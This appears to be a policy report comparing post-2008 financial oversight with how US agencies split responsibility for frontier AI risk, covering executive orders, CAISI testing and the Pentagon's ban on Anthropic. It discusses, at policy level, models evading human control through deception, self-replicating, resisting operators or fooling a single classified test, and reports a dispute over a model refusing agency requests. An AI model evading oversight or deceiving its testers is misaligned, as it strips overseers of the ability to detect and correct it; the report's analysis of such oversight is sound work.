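The OTS did notice some of the danger. According to Finn, it reported weaknesses in Financial Products' stress tests and accounting to AIG's board in March 2006, and recommended revisiting its financial models in early 2007. In March 2008 the agency downgraded AIG and warned that its oversight of the unit lacked "critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity", according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008). But examiners had never looked closely at the swaps. The commission found that a week before Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral, they judged the risk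 too small to measure after a limited review and postponed a fuller one.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, began studying AIG in August 2008 because it was considering emergency loans to more kinds of firm. The OTS told New York Fed officials that it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash. A New York Fed analyst disagreed and listed six concerns, including the clauses that would trigger cash demands after a downgrade. This supports the prediction that a second body helps when it has its own access to the facts, but the New York Fed did not supervise AIG and had only about a month before the rescue. On 16 September it lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80%. Federal authorities eventually authorised $182.3 billion in aid, according to GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International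 Group, Inc* (2011).

That same month, the OTS acted quickly to protect AIG's savings bank, which was the job Congress had created the agency to do. It restricted the bank's payments to the parent company, barred the bank from dealing with the rest of the group without the agency's knowledge, and required it to keep enough cash. Meanwhile, the parent company came close to bringing down much of the financial system.

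### The American council

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and its other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal regulators and an insurance expert. The act also set up a research office to collect data for the council. The council's strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. This takes a two-thirds vote that must include the secretary, who can therefore block any designation.

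The council was slow to close the gap that had prompted its creation. By July 2012, AIG's non-insurance business had been without a consolidated banking regulator for more than two years, according to *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), part of a quarterly report to Congress. The council designated AIG a year later, along with GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. It later designated the insurers Prudential and MetLife. By the end of 2018, none of the four companies was still designated.

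| Company | Designated | Designation ended | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | General Electric sold most of the business, and the council lifted the label |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council decided that a smaller AIG no longer threatened stability |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council decided that its failure would not threaten stability |
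| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge overturned the designation |

GE Capital is the strongest example in favor of designation, since stricter supervision gave its owner another reason to make it smaller and simpler. But companies could easily challenge designation, as MetLife showed when it sued and had its designation overturned. The judge ruled that the council had ignored its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and had failed to consider what designation would cost the company. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in January 2018.

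The council has not designated a company since MetLife. In 2019 it adopted guidance that focused on risky activities before individual firms, and in 2023, under President Biden, it made designation easier again. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) explains that the proposal would add steps and tests before any designation. The council was still working on the final version in July.

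The designations committee of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not picked any company for designation. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, noted that other FSOC committees met regularly and were watching for threats. The audit found no problem with FSOC's efforts to fulfil its mandate, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company was under detailed review.

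There is a reasonable case for designating few firms, because a risky business restricted at one company may move to another, while rules for the activity itself would cover both. The council had some success with this approach in 2012, when it publicly pressed the Securities and Exchange Commission to tighten its rules on money market funds, which hold short-term debt and had suffered a run in 2008. The commission tightened them in 2014, but investors rushed out of the funds again in March 2020 and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

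The council was still meeting in September 2026, when it approved a $9.3 million budget for fiscal year 2027 (Newsroom America, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). It can also draw on its members' much larger staffs.

### The British committee

Britain first tried giving its existing bodies more responsibility. The Banking Act 2009 made financial stability a statutory objective of the Bank of England, and the FSA later got a similar one. The coalition government that took office in May 2010 argued in *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) that these changes "assigned responsibility without appropriate powers". Its ministers had not designed the old system, so they could scrap it without admitting a mistake. Two years earlier, MPs on the Treasury Committee had advised against dismantling it.

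The government broke up the FSA, moved supervision of banks and insurers to the Bank of England, and created the Financial Policy Committee there. Parliament gave the committee its legal powers from April 2013. The committee sets an extra layer of capital (funding that absorbs losses) for banks to build up in good times and use in bad ones. It can also direct regulators to change certain rules, including limits on mortgage lending. On other matters it makes recommendations, which the two main financial regulators must either follow or publicly explain why they will not.

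The committee has used these powers. In 2014 it recommended a cap on the share of new mortgages that could be very large relative to the borrower's income. In March 2020, when the pandemic began, it cut the extra capital requirement from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending.

The committee's worst test came in September 2022. Many British pension funds had borrowed to increase their exposure to government bonds, and when bond prices fell sharply they had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop this. The committee had examined the risk in 2018, but it could not direct pension funds, which had their own regulator. Even when a single body is responsible for a risk, it needs powers over the institutions where that risk builds up.

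### Did one owner do better?

In 2009 the FSA warned against expecting too much from reorganisation, because it found that countries' success in the crisis was uncorrelated with how they had arranged supervision. Spain supervised banks through its central bank and Canada did not, but both seemed at the time to have coped relatively well. Spain later needed European loans to rescue its banks, in 2012. The United States kept more than 30 examiners from one agency inside a bank the size of Citibank, many more than Britain did, and was no better at preventing failures.

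Neither the council nor the committee has faced another crisis like 2008, so nobody can show that the British arrangement is safer, but it does make clearer who is responsible. The Bank can monitor the system, get data from firms and change some of the rules they follow. Its governor also has to answer questions from MPs, as he and two of the committee's external members did in July 2026, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The American Treasury secretary answers to Congress for the council, but its members have their own agencies to run, and its strongest power depends heavily on who is secretary. The council therefore has partial responsibility, which is still more than the Super Intelligence Force had in 2026.

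Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after the AIG rescue, and the British committee got its powers more than five years after the run on Northern Rock. These delays fit the prediction that leaders take on lasting duties later than they reorganise offices and pressure companies. It also took a crisis to overcome the agencies' habit of protecting their own jurisdictions.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

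Before 2008, banks already needed licences, inspectors could demand their records, and regulators had standard measures such as capital and liquidity. After the crisis, reformers mostly had to decide who would monitor the whole financial system and act on what they found. A government that wants to assign responsibility for the risk of losing control of AI may also have to create the licences, inspectors and measures.

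Financial crises are also common enough for officials to learn from, and governments can limit the damage with money. The Federal Reserve could lend AIG $85 billion in a day, but central bank lending could not stop an engineered pandemic. Whoever is responsible for catastrophic AI risk would therefore have to rely much more on prevention.

The comparison between financial risk and AI risk holds up well in one respect. Until June 2007, AIG's own models showed only a remote chance of loss on its swaps, even in the worst case. An AI developer's safety tests could mislead officials in the same way.

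### The council takes up AI

The American council has started to work on AI, mostly by encouraging banks to use it more. Its December 2025 annual report made AI one of four areas of focus and recommended that the council's AI working group identify "regulatory impediments" to adoption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for 'robust' use of AI in banking*. Between March and May 2026, the council and the Treasury held four roundtables with companies and regulators. In the Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the council's office, argued afterwards that reluctance to innovate can itself threaten financial stability.

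The council's July meeting covered cybersecurity and the effects of AI on labour and capital markets, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). But the council can designate only companies predominantly engaged in financial activities, which leaves out the developers of frontier models.

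## How US departments divide responsibility for frontier AI

Congress has not made any one department responsible for frontier AI models. Since 2023, presidents have divided the work by executive order, a written instruction to the departments. An order can take effect within days, but it cannot give officials powers over companies beyond those Congress has granted, and the next president can cancel it on their first day in office.

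### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest provisions applied to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gives three examples of the danger. A model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it might find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or it might evade human control through deception.

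The Commerce Department got the most important task. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to have Commerce require regular reports from companies that were training such models or planned to. The companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected their model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a model. They also had to share the results of any tests for certain dangers, including whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself and spread.

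Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about 12 days.

The other departments mostly had to carry out studies. Energy had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's answers posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Homeland Security had to examine how AI could help people make weapons of these kinds and advise the president on whether to regulate models. It also collected yearly assessments of AI risk from the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, and set up an advisory board of outside experts. Defense had to try out AI for finding flaws in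 military software and commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies. A national security memorandum of October 2024 then assigned secret testing of models for cyberattack risks to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, and secret testing for nuclear risks to Energy's nuclear weapons agency.

Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but had not finished it when President Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (notes to the US Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack). Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees the same week. Technical guidance that Commerce had already published could stay in use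 because it was only advisory.

The reporting duty was the most important provision lost when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. For about 15 months, the Commerce Department had a legal right to ask developers about loss of control, although it had no power to act on the answers. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the duty, remained in force, so Trump could have imposed the same duty himself.

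### The Action Plan of July 2025

Trump's replacement was the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of recommendations that his aides published on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Most of the assignments on catastrophic risk come near the end of the diplomacy part. The policy database AGORA keeps the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

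Under the plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would work with developers and unnamed "other agencies with relevant expertise". Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check both the order and the customer, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on their assurances.

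Homeland Security was to lead a new centre where infrastructure operators could share warnings about AI security. The department would also work with Defense, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help developers protect their models from thieves and disloyal employees. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, was to make sure emergency response teams could deal with failing AI systems.

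The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in a section on research. It says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes a programme on "AI control systems" and related problems under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. Its stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. The research could still help with loss of control, but an agency that funds research on a problem has no duty to notice when the problem occurs.

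On the day the plan came out, Bullock (2025) welcomed its section on evaluations in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but warned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. Commerce already had an office for evaluations, CAISI. A briefing paper by the House Science Committee (2026) lists the tasks that the commerce secretary gave CAISI in June 2025, including unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. But CAISI had no power to regulate, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out. Biden's order had required developers to give Commerce their test results, but under the plan CAISI had to ask for their cooperation.

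### The order of June 2026

Trump's next order addressed the narrower danger that new models could find unknown flaws in important software faster than anyone could fix them. He planned to sign it in May 2026 but canceled the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much Trump changed the AI executive order before signing it on 2 June. SiliconANGLE calls the final version narrower, and TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) cites reports that an earlier version gave the government 90 days with each model. But Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts may be right if officials had already trimmed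 the draft Politico obtained.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the job of reviewing new models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks. Within 60 days they had to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show such models to the government.

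The director of the NSA sets the threshold. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. Neither the Treasury nor Commerce is on that list, so the Treasury helps design the process but has no guaranteed say over which models enter it. Commerce has only a right to be consulted, through the head of NIST, about the process as a whole. The order does not mention CAISI.

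A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days. In the text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", the companies and infrastructure operators that get a model early so that they can repair their systems. News reports often describe the period instead as a month before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September and would also help to choose the banks.

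The order does not specify what happens if the tests find that a model is dangerous. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence or any other official permission to develop or release a model. Even if the NSA concluded that a model was a highly dangerous hacking tool, the order would not prevent the developer from releasing it.

The threshold also depends entirely on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The most capable models tend to be good at both, so the NSA may still see most of the ones that matter. But the NSA's classified test would not have to cover biology or whether a model obeys instructions, and the order does not mention loss of control. The order's section on crime tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who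 uses AI to break into computers, which assumes that a person is directing the AI.

Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, called the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured an almost hands-off approach. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), worried that officials could widen or narrow a classified threshold without telling the public.

The Treasury's clearest job under the order is to run a clearinghouse for software flaws. If five companies use their models to search the same banking software for flaws, its maintainers may receive thousands of overlapping reports and not know which to read first. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, confirm which flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. The order gave the Treasury until 2 July to form it, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director.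 AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part.

### A smaller cyber agency

CISA is involved in nearly all of this work. Besides its role in the framework and the clearinghouse, it had 30 days to issue new instructions for protecting civilian federal networks. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models in some cases.

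The agency had lost many of its staff by then. It had more than 3,300 employees in January 2025 and about 2,540 at the end of May, according to Homeland Security's plan for a government shutdown. That was already below the level in Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2026, which proposed cutting the agency from 3,732 funded positions to 2,649 and reducing its budget by about $495 million. Officials argued that the agency should return to its core mission of protecting federal networks and infrastructure, and some of the cuts fell on work against election misinformation, which has little to do with AI. But the agency needs staff to respond when, for example, a hospital asks for help with an AI-assisted attack, and the experienced people who left in 2025 are hard to replace.

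CISA also has less power than its list of tasks suggests. Its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, and it cannot order an AI developer to change a model. A 2022 law lets it require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once it finishes a rule that it postponed from 2025 to 2026. Those reports would cover attacks on networks, so CISA would still learn little about what models do in developers' own tests.

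### A secret framework

The White House finished its AI framework on time. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that a meeting with companies was planned. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

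*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) repeats some details of the framework that leaked to Axios. By this second-hand account, the framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and exempts open models, which anyone can download. If so, it leaves out the models that nobody can recall. Developers would also limit their own employees' use of a new model during the 30 days. This limit would be more useful, since few safeguards apply before release.

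It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks it works through government pressure, and that developers probably calculate that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She points out that during the eight weeks of drafting, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Competitors that saw this happen may feel unable to decline an invitation from the NSA.

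Pressure of this kind can get results without a statute, but developers can't know what they must do to satisfy officials, and the pressure may disappear when a company is on good terms with the White House. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. She wants a public threshold for which models need a review, while the tests themselves stay secret. Export controls on encryption worked like this for decades, and companies could tell from a published key length whether the rules applied to them.

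### The Pentagon as a customer

The NSA decides which models need a closer look, and it is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The department is also one of the AI industry's most important customers. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It also develops its own AI systems. The department's own directive, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the department can change that directive itself.

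The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began over limits the company had placed on Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that the military might use the model for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and he refused to lift the limits. In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, which also prevented contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

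He relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that in August a district court in California ruled against him under a section of military procurement law. That section applies only if the supplier has a bad motive, and the judge found none. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban two to one under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

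The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a real operation and that people might die as a result. It saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malice. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

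The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

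The department used its most forceful measure against a developer because the model had too many restrictions for the department's purposes. An overseer of catastrophic risk would usually object to too few. The department's position has some merit, since commanders have good reason to want equipment that works when needed, and there is a strong argument that an elected government, rather than its suppliers, should decide how its armed forces fight. But if the ruling stands, suppliers will have less reason to insist on their own limits, and nobody outside the department would be well placed to replace those limits.

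In the defence policy act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is supposed to consider systems more advanced than any in use, including artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. It must propose how the department should adopt and govern such systems and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It is one of the few bodies Congress has told to consider such AI before it exists, but its mandate concerns the military's own use and expires at the end of 2027.

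### Energy's laboratories

The Energy Department can check whether a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon would work, which private companies and most other agencies cannot do. American law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment it is created, so a developer's staff cannot look up the right answer, and those without clearance are not allowed to see it. The department runs the laboratories that design the country's warheads and employs people who know which details matter. Its supercomputers at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne were the three fastest in the world in the November 2025 ranking, although AI companies have much larger clusters for training models.

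The Department of Energy's practical help depends on developers' consent. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had worked with the department's nuclear weapons agency on a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests. The filter is useful when a developer wants it, but other developers could decline it.

The Energy Department lost its clearest mandate to develop AI tests when Trump revoked Biden's order. The Action Plan includes it in several projects, such as test facilities and the science of evaluation, but gives CAISI the lead on national security evaluations. The June 2026 order does not name the department. It has meanwhile become a larger user of AI, because Trump told it in November 2025 to build a platform for AI-driven science that he called the Genesis Mission. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and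 Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would also have it oversee AI through a compulsory testing programme that covers loss of control.

### Departments and routes

The table shows assignments in force or awaiting completion in November 2026. A dash means the department has no specific task on that route in the listed sources of law and policy.

| Department | AI-assisted cyberattack | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Military use | Loss of control | Main source | Does its power bind developers? |
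|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Clearinghouse, shared design of the framework | — | — | — | June 2026 order | No |
| Defense, with the NSA | Threshold for covered models, defence of military networks | Partner in evaluations | Reviews its own weapons | Research on AI control | June 2026 order, Action Plan, 2023 weapons directive | Only those that sell to it |
| Homeland Security, with CISA | Defence of civilian networks, shared design of the framework | — | — | Partner in a testing contest | June 2026 order, Action Plan | No |
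| Commerce, with CAISI | Evaluations, consulted on the framework | Leads evaluations | — | Partner in research on AI control | Action Plan, June 2026 order | Evaluations do not, export controls do |
| Energy | Partner in building test facilities | Nuclear expertise | — | Partner in a testing contest | Action Plan, nuclear secrecy law | Only on nuclear secrets |
| Justice | Prosecutes hackers | Prosecutes offenders | — | — | Criminal law, June 2026 order | Yes, if they commit a crime |

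All six departments deal with cyberattacks in some way. Some duplication is useful, for the reason Landau gave. But the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are building a single classified test, so any model that fools the test will fool all three. CAISI's separate, unclassified evaluations are probably the more valuable backup, provided the NSA reads them.

The column on military use lists only one department, which oversees itself. The government has expertise on weapons of mass destruction, but its legal powers apply more readily to people who make or order dangerous materials than to model developers. Biology is the weakest area because the Action Plan does not say which agency should supply biologists for CAISI's evaluations.

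The loss-of-control column lists a research programme and a "hackathon", a contest for academics to test AI systems for several qualities, including whether people can control their use. Nobody listed there has to monitor models for loss of control, receive reports about it or intervene. This is less oversight than in 2023, when Commerce could at least demand the results of tests for self-replication.

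That pattern only weakly supports the prediction that agencies will take the funded and familiar parts of AI risk and leave loss of control alone, because the White House assigned these roles and there is little public evidence of which ones the agencies wanted. DARPA does work on control, but the plan's stated reason is that the work is useful to the military, which is DARPA's core mission.

### Answers to the five questions, November 2026

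1. **Who must watch the risk?** For cyberattacks, the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, which must maintain their test as well as create it. No department has a lasting duty to watch for loss of control.

2. **Who has a right to the facts?** No department has a general right to a developer's test results. Prosecutors can demand evidence when they suspect a crime, which is usually after the harm.

3. **Who may stop or change a model?** Nobody can under the June 2026 order. Commerce can restrict exports and the Pentagon can stop buying, but Congress wrote those powers for other purposes, and a company that does not sell to the military can ignore the second one.

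4. **Who has the staff and the money?** The NSA and Energy have deep expertise, each in its own field, while CISA has shrunk. The June 2026 order provides no new funds. It depends on money that Congress has already approved, and it tells the budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for research on finding software flaws.

5. **Who answers for failure?** No single official does. The order does not require anyone to report to Congress on how the framework performs, and it gives the public no right to sue if agencies ignore it. De Mooy noted in August that a pending bill would make Commerce tell congressional leaders when it learned of a serious AI incident. Until something like it passes, Congress may first hear of a failure from the company responsible or from the press.

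## The US centre that tests frontier models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing unit, is the closest thing the United States has to a dedicated office for frontier AI, and it has some of the strongest technical experts in Washington. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), the Trump administration had sidelined it, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally required to listen to it.

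### From safety to standards

The Biden administration created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute, following the president's executive order of October 2023. It put the institute in NIST, a measurement laboratory whose standards companies mostly adopt by choice. The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would provide its major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested two models before their release.

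Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and changed its priorities. According to SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, it would now be industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. Its tasks changed little when it was renamed again in autumn 2026.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out those tasks. The centre writes voluntary guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads the government's unclassified evaluations. The evaluations are supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance. A test can show that a model finds flaws in banking software, but it can't easily show that the model would resist its operators in a situation nobody has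 staged yet. The wording allows work on loss of control, but a cautious director could also cite it as a reason to do none.

CAISI must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It therefore has to argue against some foreign rules meant to control the models it checks for dangers.

### How the testing works

The centre needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements on 5 May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta was not included in that announcement or the earlier one covering Anthropic and OpenAI. That month, the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why.

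Suppose CAISI's testers find that a model can guide a novice through an attack on a water company, four days before its planned release. CAISI can tell the developer, propose a fix and warn other agencies, but it cannot delay the release or require the fix. If the developer then stops cooperating, CAISI cannot demand further access to the model. The Commerce Department has power over exports, but other officials in the department exercise it.

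Outsiders cannot easily judge how much CAISI's tests achieve. Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Transformer noted that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute, AISI, and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found problems that the companies left out. Its lack of regulatory powers cannot fully explain the difference, because AISI has none either. AISI's larger budget and staff probably explain part of it.

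CAISI has more reliable access to many Chinese models than to American ones, because Chinese developers often publish their model weights and CAISI can download and test those models without asking anyone. NIST lists evaluations of several DeepSeek models, including V4 Pro in April 2026, and of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. CAISI also checks foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Its findings can help American agencies decide which models to avoid. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, CAISI can also support evaluations before agencies buy a model.

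### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI's testers cannot judge every answer themselves, because some of the necessary knowledge is secret or lies outside their profession. So in November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

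The members develop tests together, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts act as attackers to see what a model will do. The National Institutes of Health can supply people who know how pathogens behave, which partly fills the gap in biology that Trump's Action Plan left. CAISI can also learn from agencies that do classified work.

TRAINS is a coordinating body. Its chair can ask the NSA for help but cannot order it to help, and a busy laboratory may keep its virologists on other work. The founding announcement listed nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as fields for testing. It allowed for other fields but did not mention loss of control.

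### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Sources put CAISI's 2026 funding at either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems. Transformer reached the higher figure by spreading the loan over two years, which added $5 million a year. The loan money is temporary, so it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

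The loan also explains why some comparisons put AISI's budget at eight times CAISI's and others at almost six times. Both imply that the British institute's budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. In July, CAISI's team included Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. A few people of that quality can do a lot, but the budget limits how many CAISI can employ. If each expert costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, a budget of $15 million would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

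### A year of departures

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, reportedly in part because of its hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him.

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to several people familiar with the matter cited by the Wall Street Journal and relayed in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help attackers. But a summary that leaves out the method would carry much less risk, and without a summary the public cannot tell whether CAISI found anything or whether the developer fixed it.

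The halt was not complete. NIST published an item on CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June, after the news broke. It later published one on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance under the centre's new name on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The administration may have restricted only reports on American models, or it may have relaxed the rule. If it restricted only reports on American models, the public can now learn more from CAISI about Chinese models than about the American ones to which the US government has privileged access.

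Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI since then. CAISI had tested at least one of the Anthropic models that the government restricted in June, but its findings seem to have had little influence on that decision.

In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a stronger examiner because a competent, predictable office could be much easier to deal with than presidential advisers who disagree with one another.

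### Closer to the White House

According to two former government officials cited in the same article, the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account is fairly weak evidence, but it fits the October reports that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

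Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

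Being in Commerce had given CAISI little protection, which strengthens the case for the move. The White House had already removed one director, and the administration had stopped many of the reports. The Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and other senior officials were making the important decisions about models, and CAISI's experts were at most briefing them. An expert who works in the same building as those officials is more likely to be heard before a decision than one who sends a report from Maryland.

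But influence and independence need not conflict. The government's economic statisticians brief the White House and also publish figures that embarrass it, on dates they announce in advance. CAISI has no comparable duty to publish, and an informal reporting line does not create one. If its staff warn the White House about a model and nobody acts, Congress may never learn of the warning. If CAISI regularly published results on American models, that would be good evidence that it had kept its independence after the move.

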